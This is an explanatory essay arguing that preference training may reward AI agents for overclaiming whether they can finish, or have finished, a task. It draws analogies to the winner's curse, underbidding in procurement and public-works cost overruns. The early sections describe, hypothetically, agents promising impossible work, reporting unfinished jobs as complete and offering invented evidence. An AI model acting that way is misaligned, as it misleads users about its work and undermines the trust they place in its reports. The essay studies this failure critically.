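# Why preference training may reward AI agents that overclaim they can finish a task

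## Feasibility claims, preference training and the argument to be tested

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses a computer's tools to carry out a task. Before and during the work, the agent tells its user, explicitly or by implication, whether it can do the task, and afterwards whether it has done it. An agent overclaims when it claims more ability or success than the facts support. One explanation is preference training, in which developers train a model toward the outputs that human judges, or a model imitating them, prefer. If judges like confident promises and cannot see how the task turns out, training may reward those promises whether or not the agent keeps them, much as a client who always accepts the lowest bid tends to hire whoever has underestimated the work.

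Suppose a company wants to move its customer database from an old server to a new host. At six in the evening, an employee asks an agent to finish the job before the office opens at eight the next morning. The agent can log in to both machines, but the payment records are in encrypted tables, and the only person with the key is an administrator who has gone home. The model behind the agent might produce either of two replies. In the partial offer, the agent says it will move everything except the payment records and explains that it lacks the key. In the full promise, it says it will move the whole database by eight.

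The whole job is an infeasible task, meaning the agent cannot complete it with the tools, information and permissions it currently has. The partial offer therefore includes a capability refusal, which means declining something because one cannot do it rather than on ethical grounds. But the employee doesn't know about the key, so the full promise sounds better when they read the two replies side by side at six o'clock.

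### How preference training works

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to write its next command. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes fixing a software bug as a sequence of file edits, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and test runs. The same model writes the commands and the promise to the employee, so training that changes what the model tends to write can change both.

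A model first learns to continue text from a large body of writing. Developers then turn it into an assistant in further stages, which Lambert (2025) describes in order in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of requests and good answers. Preference training comes next. Lambert explains that it uses people's choices between replies because nobody can write down a precise formula for a good reply.

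Developers have the model write two or more replies to the same request and ask a judge which is best. They use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies in a way that predicts the judges' preferences. Then they have the first model write new replies, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the first model to make high-scoring replies more likely. This last step does not require the human judges.

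In the database case, a judge would see the request and both replies as they stood at six in the evening. If the judge picks the full promise, the training data gains one comparison in which an unqualified yes beat a caveat. The reward model learns only from such text, which does not record what state the database was in by eight.

Lambert calls the reward model's score a proxy, at best correlated with how well the trained model serves people in use. If developers optimise against the score too hard, it keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines, which is known as over-optimisation. One of the book's examples is the long, confident-sounding reply that scores well without being more helpful. A model's promise about its own ability is a narrower case than confident tone in general, but judges' preferences would shape the model in the same way.

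Reward can come from an automatic check as well as from approval. Lambert describes this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as the newest type of training at this stage. The check might be whether a piece of code passes its tests. For the database job, a script could compare the records on the two machines. A developer can use both methods on the same model, so preference training is one of several influences on what an agent promises.

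### What counts as overclaiming

The full promise is a feasibility claim, meaning an explicit or implied statement, before or during a task, that the agent can complete it. If the agent reports at seven the next morning that the whole database has moved, it makes a completion claim, a statement after the work that the task is done. An agent that starts copying without mentioning the key makes an implied feasibility claim, and so does one that reports at two in the morning that everything is on schedule.

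Researchers who study agents' forecasts make a similar distinction. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, separate in-advance confidence, which a model states before making an attempt, from after-the-fact confidence, which it states about an answer it has already produced. Kaddour and colleagues also ask for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a task. The timing affects what a listener can check. The employee can open the new database at seven in the morning and look for the payment records, but at six the evening before there is no result to look at, and testing the promise would mean doing some of the agent's work. One claim can also be true when the other is false. An agent that rightly promised a feasible job may stop early and report it finished, and one that promised an impossible job may admit in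 the morning that it failed.

Overclaiming concerns what an agent states, while overconfidence means that it estimates its chance of success above the true rate. If the agent overlooked the missing key and put its chances at 95%, the full promise would be both overconfident and an overclaim. If it found the key missing, put its chances near zero and promised anyway, it would overclaim without being overconfident. The two are hard to separate in practice because Barkan et al. and Kaddour et al. measure a model's estimate by asking for it, and the answer is itself a statement that can be affected by the same training pressures as other statements.

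Unlike overclaiming, lying requires the speaker to believe a statement is false and intend the listener to believe it. The full promise could be a lie if the agent had already run into the access error. If the agent had never checked, the promise would be careless but still an overclaim. Whether language models have the beliefs and intentions that lying requires is contested, but the argument from preference training doesn't depend on the answer. Judges reward what the agent writes, which may be the same with or without deceit.

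Sycophancy is closer to overclaiming. Lambert defines it as a model's propensity to tell users what they want to hear, and gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, which praised a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. Most people who hand over a job want to hear that it will get done, so promising to finish all of it will often be sycophantic too. But the two differ when the user distrusts AI and expects the agent to fail. A sycophantic agent would agree with that user and say it couldn't even copy the tables, which it could have done easily.

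Hallucination is presenting invented content as fact. An agent that reports matching record counts it never computed has hallucinated, and if it offers them as proof that the whole database has moved, it has also overclaimed. But an agent can overclaim without inventing anything. It can read and report every permission correctly and still promise the whole job, even though finishing depends on the administrator answering an email at midnight.

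### Measuring forecasts of success

It takes a run of jobs, not a single failure, to show that a forecast of 90% was wrong. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual success rates. If an agent is well calibrated, nine in ten of the jobs to which it gives 90% should succeed. Discrimination is how well an agent gives higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail.

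Barkan and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues both measure overconfidence as the average estimated chance of success minus the actual success rate. Suppose an agent takes on ten database moves. It gives five of them a 90% chance of success, and three succeed. It gives the other five a 60% chance, and one succeeds. Its average estimate is 75% and its success rate is 40%, so its overconfidence is 35 percentage points. Kaddour and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro review finished programming work by an agent running the same model. The reviewer's estimates averaged 77% and the true success rate was 22%, an overconfidence of 55 points.

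Expected calibration error (ECE) groups similar forecasts, takes the absolute gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each group, and averages those gaps, weighted by group size. In the example the gaps are 30 and 40 points, so the ECE is 0.35. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each job's forecast and its outcome, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. Perfect forecasts score 0, and an agent that always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. The agent in the example scores 0.325, so the employee would do better to ignore its forecasts and assume even odds.

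The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. The agent ranks the equivalent of 17 correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table compares its forecasts with two other ways of forecasting the same ten jobs.

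| Forecasts | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five jobs, 60% for five | 35 points | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.71 |
| The same, each lowered by 35 points | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2025 | 0.71 |
| 40% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

Lowering every forecast by the same amount corrects most of the calibration error but does not improve discrimination. The flat 40% forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which jobs to hand over. The employee at six o'clock needs discrimination above all, because the decision depends on whether tonight's job will fail.

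### How often agents still fail

An AI agent's promise to move a database overnight is no longer far-fetched. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, an announcement dated 9 November 2026, the AI developer Anthropic reports that the new models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. The company's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes an agent that can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents.

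The same page reports a score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on paid freelance work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. Agents received the original brief and files, and evaluators compared their work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best of six agents passed on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic now reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at its high-effort setting, against 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score has risen sixteenfold in about a year, but Fable 5.2 still falls below the standard on nearly six projects in ten.

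Evaluators judged 35.7% of the 2025 agents' deliverables incomplete. Some agents handed in eight seconds of video when the brief had asked for eight minutes. Submitting such a file as the finished job implies a claim that the job is complete, although the index scores only the work and not what the agent said about it. Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes checking each project, even with a professional's finished version for comparison. The index includes no overnight database moves because Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end development (work on servers and databases) as too hard to evaluate on their web platform. The employee has much the same difficulty checking whether a database move is complete.

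Tests at the research group Epoch AI, on tasks from its own daily work, support the same conclusion. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the leading models in October averaged 65% on the group's marking scheme. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Work that is two-thirds right resembles the database without its payment records, which matches the partial offer rather than the full promise.

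An agent's failure rate doesn't measure overclaiming, because an agent that gave fair warning would have failed just as often. But the success rate determines how useful a feasibility claim is to a client. When agents succeeded on one project in forty, a client could disregard any promise to finish. When they succeed on two in five, the client needs to know which ones, and the agent's own claim is often the first evidence available.

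### The argument in five premises

The case that preference training rewards overclaiming needs all of the following to hold, at least in part.

1. Claims vary, and can err upward. Given the same job several times, a model will sometimes make the partial offer and sometimes the full promise, and some of its replies will overclaim. Without this variation training would have nothing to select.

2. Judges favour the optimistic claim. Between two replies that differ in nothing else, they more often choose the full promise. This has to mean more than that judges like capable agents. If agents that promise more also deliver more, it is sensible to give a promise some weight, and the argument needs judges to give it more weight than it deserves as evidence.

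3. Judges often cannot see the outcome when they judge. They may be comparing replies at six in the evening, before any work exists, or reading a completion report the next morning without the time, access or skill to check it.

4. Training turns the preference into a disposition. The reward model picks up the pattern from many comparisons, and optimisation against it makes the agent readier to promise whole jobs, including jobs unlike any that the judges saw.

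5. No later penalty cancels the gain. Automatic tests, judges who see finished work or complaints from users might supply one. The penalty has to fall on the claim, though. A check that gives zero to every failed migration, whether the agent had promised success or warned of the missing key, punishes the failure and leaves the promise as profitable as before.

If the premises hold, agents will overclaim more after preference training than before it, even if no developer wants this and the agents don't intend to deceive. The size of the increase depends on how strongly each premise holds, and a partial failure of one could reverse the effect. Suppose judges learn the outcome in only one comparison out of three. The full promise could still lose on average if those who learn it penalize a broken promise more than twice as heavily as the other judges reward an untested one.

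## Why choosing the most optimistic estimate selects for error

Under the first two premises, claims about a job vary and the judge picks the more hopeful one. Economists have studied this kind of selection in auctions since the late 1960s and found that it can leave the winner worse off than expected, even when every bidder is honest and the estimates are right on average.

### Oil leases and the winner's curse

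In 1971 Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Arco, tried to explain why the industry earned so little from drilling rights bought at auction. AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* recounts that Arco had once won everything it bid on in a sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, quotes the engineers' finding that, leaving out the years before 1950, the Gulf of Mexico had paid the industry "something less than the local credit union".

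A tract of seabed holds the same oil whoever drills it, so it is worth roughly the same to every company. Economists call this a common value. The companies can't see the oil, so each relies on its own experts, whose estimates vary widely. The highest bid tends to come from the company with the highest estimate, which is also the one most likely to have overestimated. Capen named this the winner's curse. Thaler distinguishes a severe form, in which the winner loses money, from a milder one, in which the winner makes less than it expected.

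The evidence from oil leases is stronger for the milder form. Thaler reports that Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen studied 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau used different assumptions about prices and interest rates and concluded that the companies had made profits. But they also calculated that 12 of 18 regular bidders would have earned more by bidding lower. The median bidder would have done best by cutting its bids by about a third.

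The economist Robert Wilson had published a mathematical model of such auctions in 1969. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) explains its central result with two bidders. Each bidder's estimate equals the true value plus a random error that averages zero. Before the auction, a bidder's best guess of the value is its own estimate. If it wins, it learns that the other bidder's estimate was lower, which is evidence that its own was too high, so it should lower its guess. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, state that, for any number of bidders, the winner will on average have overestimated even if all the estimates are unbiased.

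### When the lowest estimate wins

In procurement, the lowest bid wins, so the winner's curse falls on whoever most underestimates the cost. Suppose the company with the database hires a contractor to move it, and the job would cost any contractor $100,000. The contractors' independent estimates follow a normal distribution with a mean of $100,000 and a standard deviation of $10,000, so about two in three fall between $90,000 and $110,000. Each contractor bids its own estimate plus a margin of $5,000.

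| Number of contractors | Average lowest estimate | Average winning bid | Winner's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 105 | profit of 5 |
| 2 | 94.4 | 99.4 | loss of 0.6 |
| 5 | 88.4 | 93.4 | loss of 6.6 |
| 10 | 84.6 | 89.6 | loss of 10.4 |

The contractors' estimates are honest and unbiased, and the loss comes entirely from choosing the lowest bid. If the company chose a contractor at random and paid its bid, the contractor would make 5 on average, however many had bid. A buyer who kept records would see that jobs with five bidders cost an average of 11.6 more than the winner's estimate, and might reasonably suspect cheating. Deliberate lowballing, which means bidding below the expected cost to win, would widen this gap, but the gap would exist without it.

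The gap grows with the number of bidders, though more and more slowly, and in proportion to the size of their errors. Selection therefore does the most harm when many bidders compete for a job that is hard to estimate. If the contractors halved the standard deviation of their errors to 5, the lowest of five estimates would average 94.2, and the winner's loss would shrink from 6.6 to 0.8.

### When some bidders really are better

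So far the contractors have differed only in their luck. In practice some are more efficient, and a low estimate may come from a firm that can do the job cheaply. Suppose that true costs also vary from one contractor to another, following a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *T*, and that estimation errors have standard deviation *E*. The best guess of a contractor's true cost, given its estimate, is then:

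expected true cost = *m* + *w* × (estimate − *m*), where *w* = *T*² / (*T*² + *E*²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate towards the average. The weight *w* is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences between contractors. The results below are for five contractors, with an average true cost of 100 and errors with a standard deviation of 10.

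| Spread of true costs (*T*) | Average lowest estimate | That contractor's average true cost | Share of the apparent advantage that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.4 | 100 | 0% |
| 5 | 87.0 | 97.4 | 20% |
| 10 | 83.6 | 91.8 | 50% |
| 20 | 74.0 | 79.2 | 80% |

When contractors' true costs vary, choosing the lowest estimate gets a buyer a better contractor than choosing at random. But the chosen estimate is also too low, so a buyer who is right to hire the lowest bidder can still be wrong to trust the estimate.

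Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same effect outside auctions. A decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest estimate should expect the chosen option to fall short of it. They propose the adjustment shown above, which they call disciplined skepticism. In one of their examples, a decision-maker chooses among three options, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the average disappointment is 0.85. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced their original figures for unequal options, which were too low. In the corrected figures, when the true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and is still disappointed by 0.54 on average. When they are two standard deviations apart, the choice is right 92% of the time and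 the average disappointment is 0.21.

Shrinkage changes all the estimates, but it can change their order only when some are more reliable than others. Suppose two contractors come from a field whose true costs average 100 with a standard deviation of 10. One estimates 85, but its errors have a standard deviation of 20, so its expected true cost is 97. The other estimates 90, and its errors have a standard deviation of 5, so its expected true cost is 92. A buyer who takes the lower estimate hires the firm with the higher expected cost.

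The formula needs reliable estimates of the average cost and of how much contractors really differ, and a buyer without records of past jobs may have neither. Companies that run thousands of similar trials do have such records. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd (2026) tested a version of the method at Meta and found that it reduced bias more than existing methods.

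### How a careful bidder corrects

Bidders can avoid the winner's curse by allowing for it. A careful contractor works out how much the job will cost if its own estimate is the lowest, and raises its estimate to that amount before adding any profit. In the example where the job costs every contractor the same, this means adding 11.6 with five bidders and 15.4 with ten. If every contractor does this, the one with the lowest estimate still wins, but its bid covers the cost on average.

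More rivals therefore give a bidder a reason to bid lower, because there is less room for profit, and a reason to bid higher, because the winner is more likely to have made a large mistake. Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989), in *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, worked this out for a laboratory auction in which each estimate was equally likely to fall anywhere within a fixed distance of the true cost. Suppose that distance is $12 and a bidder's estimate is $150. If it is the lowest of four estimates, the expected cost is $157.20, compared with $159 if it is the lowest of seven. The best bid, assuming everyone else also bids well, is about $162 in both cases, so the winner's expected profit is smaller with seven bidders.

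Real tenders involve both common costs, such as bad ground that would delay any builder, and costs particular to each firm. De Silva and Rosa (2025), in *Winner's Curse and Entry in Highway Procurement*, split a rational bid into two parts: the cost the firm should expect if it wins, and a markup for profit. They applied this model to bridge contracts in Oklahoma, where contractors may not know the soil conditions until they dig. In their simulations, removing the uncertainty about costs lowered the winning bid on a typical project by 4.4%. Buyers therefore bear much of the cost of the winner's curse, because contractors raise their bids to protect themselves against it.

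The correction can be so large that adding bidders raises the price. Hong and Shum (2002), in *Increasing Competition and the Winner's Curse*, studied construction tenders in New Jersey and found that for a large subset of them, the median cost to the state rose with the number of bidders. Their earlier draft attributed this to the type of work, because nearly all the uncertainty in highway contracts was common to the bidders, while in bridge repairs the firms' own costs also mattered.

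Michigan's highway tenders offer weaker evidence of the same effect. Asphalt must arrive hot, so a firm with a plant near the site has an advantage, and its rivals would normally have to bid lower to compete. In *Spatial Competition and Interdependent Costs in Highway Procurement*, Somaini (2011) found that four of the five largest firms did not bid lower near their main rivals' plants. That could have other causes, so Somaini used a model that allowed for several, and estimated that common costs and overlapping information weaken the effect of competition on the state's costs by 28%. On this estimate, competition still saves the state money, but less than a standard model would predict.

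All three studies estimate how large the correction should be and what it costs the buyer, but their models assume that firms bid rationally and make the correction in full.

### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments can test that assumption because the experimenter knows the true value. In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Thaler reports that each jar was worth $8 and the students' average guess was only $5.13, yet the average winning bid over 48 auctions was $10.01. The typical student was too pessimistic but the winners were still too optimistic, so a group's average estimate is a poor guide to the winner's estimate.

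Thaler also describes experiments by Kagel and Levin in which the number of bidders varied. Groups of three to five made about 65% of the profit that rational bidding would have earned them. Groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction, whereas rational bidding would have earned them $4.68. People bid more aggressively when they faced more rivals, although they should have bid more cautiously.

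Dyer and colleagues ran their lowest-bid-wins auction with students and then with construction executives who had, on average, more than 20 years in the industry. With four bidders, the executives lost an average of $1.01 per auction. That loss was too small and variable to distinguish from breaking even, but rational bidding would have earned $5.42. Two thirds of their winning bids were below the cost they should have expected given that their estimate was the lowest. When the number of bidders rose to seven, the executives raised their bids slightly, but not enough, and their losses grew.

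Practice doesn't help much. In another experiment that Thaler describes, 69 business students made offers for a company whose owner knew its value and would sell only if the offer was high enough. The best offer was zero, because the owner would accept a price only when the company was worth too little to justify it. The students played 20 rounds and saw their results after each one, but only five learned to bid a dollar or less.

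In most of these experiments, people were unsure of an amount, such as the cost of a job. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) examines auctions in which bidders are instead unsure of a probability, such as the chance that a struggling company will fail to repay a bond. UCLA Anderson Review reports that people in the laboratory overbid when the value was uncertain but bid close to the rational level when the probability was uncertain. A feasibility claim is closer to a probability of success than to a price, so people may handle it better than the coin jars suggest. Bidding well also requires a reason to care about being wrong. In the auctions run by Kagel and Levin and by Dyer and colleagues, losses came out of a starting balance that the experimenters had supplied, and anyone whose balance ran out had to stop bidding.

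### Bidders who can walk away

If construction executives bid this badly at work, they should soon go bankrupt. Dyer and colleagues suggest that executives avoid the curse in their own trade by using rules of thumb that don't carry over to a laboratory. *Bidding in Common Value Auctions*, a later study, adds that the industry has ways of letting contractors escape the consequences of bidding too low. This gives contractors less reason to correct for the curse when they bid.

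Limited liability is one such escape, because it means a firm can lose no more than its own assets. Suppose the database move will cost either 80 or 120, with equal probability, and the contractor finds out which only after it signs. A wealthy firm that would have to finish the job must bid at least 100 to break even. A small firm with only 5 to lose can break even by bidding 85. It makes 5 if the cost is 80, and if the cost is 120, it forfeits its 5 to the buyer and abandons the job.

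The small firm wins, and the buyer appears to save 15. But if the firm walks away, the buyer must pay 120 for someone else to do the work, plus, say, 10 for the disruption, less the 5 it recovers. The buyer therefore pays 85 half the time and 125 the other half, an average of 105, when the wealthy firm would have done the job for 100. The small firm bid low because most of the loss in the bad outcome falls on the buyer, not because it misjudged the job. It knows as well as its rival that the expected cost is 100.

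The lowest bid can come from the bidder with the least to lose. *Optimal Auctions of Procurement Contracts* (Birulin, 2014) describes a model by Zheng in which all contractors face the same uncertain cost and differ only in their assets. The contractor with the fewest assets wins and is the most likely to default. Birulin cites business records showing that more than 80,000 American contractors filed for bankruptcy between 1990 and 1997, leaving unfinished projects and over $21 billion in liabilities. These figures show how often others bear the loss, but they don't measure how many of the firms bid low because they could walk away.

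A contractor may benefit from the possibility of default without actually defaulting. Chang, Salmon and Saral (2013), in *Procurement Auctions with Renegotiation and Wealth Constraints*, compared strong sellers, who could absorb any loss, with weak ones, who would default on any loss. If a strong seller asks for more money after winning, the buyer can refuse, knowing that the seller will finish anyway. A weak seller's threat to quit is credible, and replacing the seller is expensive, so the buyer has reason to pay. In theory, weak sellers should therefore win with very low bids and bargain the price up afterwards, and people's behaviour in laboratory auctions shifted in that direction.

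The result depends on how much a default costs the seller. When Chang and colleagues ruled out renegotiation and set a default penalty larger than the loss from finishing the job, their theory predicted that weak sellers would bid as if they were especially averse to losses. Even a bidder with few assets will bid cautiously if defaulting costs it more than losing the contract.

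## Underbidding and cost overruns in public procurement

A public project such as a railway usually goes through two contests before construction begins. At the approval stage, a promoter, such as a city government, estimates what the line will cost and asks a ministry or parliament for the money. At the contract stage, construction firms bid for the work. In the database example, the IT department would first persuade the board to pay for a move, and contractors would then compete to carry it out.

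An AI agent whose promise wins a judge's preference is more like a promoter seeking approval for a project than a contractor bidding to build it. The promoter only has to persuade people who can't yet see the result, and the promoter's estimate doesn't commit anyone to a price. A contractor has to do the work for the price it bid, at least until it can renegotiate.

### Estimates that win approval

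*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final construction costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates available when the authorities decided to build, after adjusting for inflation. The projects were in 20 countries, opened between 1927 and 1998, and were worth about $90 billion in 1995 prices.

| Projects | Average overrun | Standard deviation (percentage points) | How many |
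|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20.4% | 29.9 | 167 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 62.4 | 33 |
| Rail | 44.7% | 38.4 | 58 |
| All | 27.6% | 38.7 | 258 |

Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and overruns were no smaller in recent decades than in earlier ones. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that honest forecasting errors would fall on both sides of the true cost and would shrink as methods improved. They doubt that optimism explains the one-sided errors, because a whole profession would have had to stay optimistic for 70 years. They conclude that the best explanation is strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately understate costs to get their projects started. Promoters have a strong incentive to do this, and the penalties for having been too optimistic are generally small. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues say they have not finally proved this explanation, because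 nobody had asked the promoters of a large sample of projects about their intentions.

The statistical part of this argument has a gap, because all 258 projects had won approval and low estimates help a project win it. Suppose a ministry considers three rail lines at a time, each of which would actually cost 100, and funds the one with the lowest estimate. If the estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 20, the lowest of the three will be 83 on average. The funded lines will cost about 20% more in total than their estimates, and seven in eight will overrun, even though every forecaster was honest. Real ministries don't choose on cost alone, and real projects differ in cost, which would weaken the effect. Still, an overrun in nearly nine projects out of ten does not by itself rule out honest error.

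The lack of improvement over time is harder to explain by honest error. Better estimating methods should have made the errors smaller, which would have reduced the effect of selection. Honest error could still be the explanation if projects became harder to estimate as methods improved.

Professionals have also probably not learned to correct their optimism. The construction executives in Dyer and colleagues' experiment had long careers and still bid too low. Railway forecasters get even less practice, since a line can take a decade to build and the person who estimated its cost may have left by then.

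The most direct evidence of deception comes from people who admitted it. The planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American transit projects, and several said they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) quotes Wachs's account of a planner who repeatedly lowered the cost forecast and raised the passenger forecast for a local politician competing for a federal grant. When the finished project cost more and carried fewer people than forecast, the politician blamed the staff's mistakes. Wachs studied few projects and acknowledged that most of the evidence was circumstantial.

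Later interviews in Britain produced similar accounts. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) quotes a planner at a local transport authority: "You will often as a planner know the real costs." The planner said it was hard to tell politicians and private partners that the budget was too low, because they knew that high costs made national funding less likely. Such a statement shows that someone expected a higher cost and withheld it, which an overrun alone does not. But a handful of admissions can't establish how much of the average overrun comes from deception.

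### Survival of the unfittest

Flyvbjerg uses the phrase "survival of the un-fittest" to describe what happens when authorities choose among projects whose promoters have exaggerated by different amounts. Suppose two cities compete for one grant. The northern city's rail line would cost 100 and bring benefits worth 130, and the city reports both figures honestly. The southern city's line would cost 120 and bring benefits worth 120, but the city reports a cost of 90 and benefits of 150.

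| | True cost | True benefits | Reported cost | Reported benefits | Reported benefits per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern line | 100 | 130 | 100 | 130 | 1.30 |
| Southern line | 120 | 120 | 90 | 150 | 1.67 |

The ministry funds the southern line, which overruns by a third and barely repays its cost. The exaggeration made the overrun larger and changed which line the ministry built. If the northern city had misstated its figures in the same proportions, it would have reported benefits of 2.17 per unit of cost and won. Exaggeration therefore distorts the choice most when some promoters exaggerate much more than others. When all promoters exaggerate equally, the better project can still win, and the main harm is that the ministry expects too much from it.

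Flyvbjerg claims that the projects that look best on paper turn out worst, but only "other things being equal". A rail line that looks best may really be better than its rivals, just as a contractor who bids low may really be cheaper.

Promoters can also overstate benefits. Flyvbjerg reports that rail lines carried on average 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast. The Channel Tunnel's owner told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but construction went 80% over budget in real terms, and revenues were half the forecast. The 10% figure would have been right if almost nothing went wrong, but many investors could have taken it for the likely outcome. The World Bank calls such forecasting the EGAP principle, for "everything goes according to plan". A forecast that describes the plan accurately can still overclaim what the project will deliver.

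### The dispute over baselines and scope

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, dispute both the measurements and the explanation. They argue that measuring from the decision to build inflates overruns, and would measure from the budget at the time of the contract instead. They attribute overruns mainly to complexity and to changes in what the project includes, and call the choice between error and lying a false dichotomy.

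The size of a cost overrun depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the board approves the database move on an estimate of $100,000, the winning contractor bids $125,000, and the final bill is $131,250. The overrun is 31% of the approved estimate but only 5% of the contract price. The contractor kept fairly close to its bid, but the board approved the project using an estimate that was far too low.

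In their 2018 reply, Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that the contract is the right baseline for judging contractors. They measure overruns from the decision to build because they want to know whether decision-makers had accurate information, and later estimates can't have informed that decision. That is the right choice for the approval stage. They add that politicians often commit to a project well before the formal decision, when the estimate is typically even lower.

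Overruns are harder to judge when a project's scope changes. During planning, the Los Angeles Blue Line light railway acquired safer level crossings, better pavements and new fences. The final cost was for a different, safer railway, so comparing it with the first estimate may seem unfair. However, Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued in 2002 that promoters routinely leave out safety and environmental work that they will have to add later, a practice known as salami tactics because the costs are added a slice at a time. Whether the Blue Line's first estimate was misleading depends on whether its planners could have foreseen the additions. If they expected to need the fences and left them out, they misled whoever approved the line. The estimate might have been sound if the authorities later decided to pay for a better railway.

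According to the 2018 reply, scope changes cause overruns but are not the root cause. Planners know from past projects that designs tend to grow, even if they can't predict how a particular one will, so a good estimate would include an allowance for growth. This argument is persuasive about averages but less so about a single project, where the extra money may have bought something the authorities wanted.

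The two sides also disagree about the data. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui say the 258 projects do not represent transport projects in general. Flyvbjerg and colleagues, who included every project with usable records, agree, but they expect the true overruns to be larger because managers have reason to withhold embarrassing results. Their later collections, the largest covering 2,062 projects, gave similar results. They also point out that Love's earlier study of 58 Australian projects found overruns in 95%, measured from the contract. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, found overruns in only 34% of projects in a larger database, but it measured mainly from after the main contracts were awarded and removed 56 projects with extreme overruns.

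Flyvbjerg and colleagues' explanation has also changed. In 2002 they rejected optimism as a primary cause, but in 2018 they named human bias, "psychological and political", as the root cause and described delusion and deception as complementary. The later explanation is easier to defend, but it gives up the earlier claim that error cannot explain the record. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, rejected the psychological explanation too, arguing that the evidence for it comes from flawed methods.

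### How road contractors bid when they expect changes

When a contractor bids low and then bills more, it looks as if it planned to bargain the price up later. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2007) examined whether California's road contractors do this, using 414 paving contracts from 1999 and 2000 on which 271 firms submitted 1,938 bids. The winning bid averaged $3.2 million, and the state paid an average of $155,092 more than the winning bid, or about 5% of the state's cost estimate.

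California's transport department, Caltrans, lists every item that a job needs, such as asphalt, and estimates the quantity of each. Contractors bid a price per unit for each item. Caltrans multiplies those prices by its estimated quantities, adds up the results and awards the contract to the bidder with the lowest total. The final payment depends mostly on the quantities actually used. The two sides may also negotiate further payments for large deviations from the estimates or for extra work, and Caltrans can deduct money for late or faulty work.

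Bajari and colleagues found that contractors' bids were 96 cents higher for every dollar of extra work that followed, $1.57 higher for every dollar of upward price adjustments, and $7.36 higher for every dollar that Caltrans later deducted. If contractors had expected to profit from these changes, competition should have led them to bid a dollar less for every dollar of expected profit. Bajari and colleagues infer that contractors anticipate changes and expect them to cost more than they bring in.

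Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis call the additional expense adaptation costs, which include disruption to the work and the effort of arguing over payment. One of them saw an example as a student on a road crew that was laying hot asphalt over an old concrete highway. The heat made the sealant in the concrete's cracks burst through the new surface. Labourers had to clear thousands of cracks by hand while lorries waited to unload, and the contractor and the state disagreed about the method and the bill. In the published version of the study (2014), the researchers estimate adaptation costs at 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid, much more than the contractors' profit markups.

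These results count against lowballing as the usual explanation for California's overruns, but they don't exclude it. A difficult site could raise both the bids and the number of later changes, which would make it seem that contractors were charging for the changes. Some supervising engineers approve more changes than others, so Bajari and colleagues compared jobs under different engineers to reduce this problem, and they still found large adaptation costs. Their model also assumes that all bidders have the same accurate expectations about quantities, so it leaves out the winner's curse and can't show whether winners misjudged the work.

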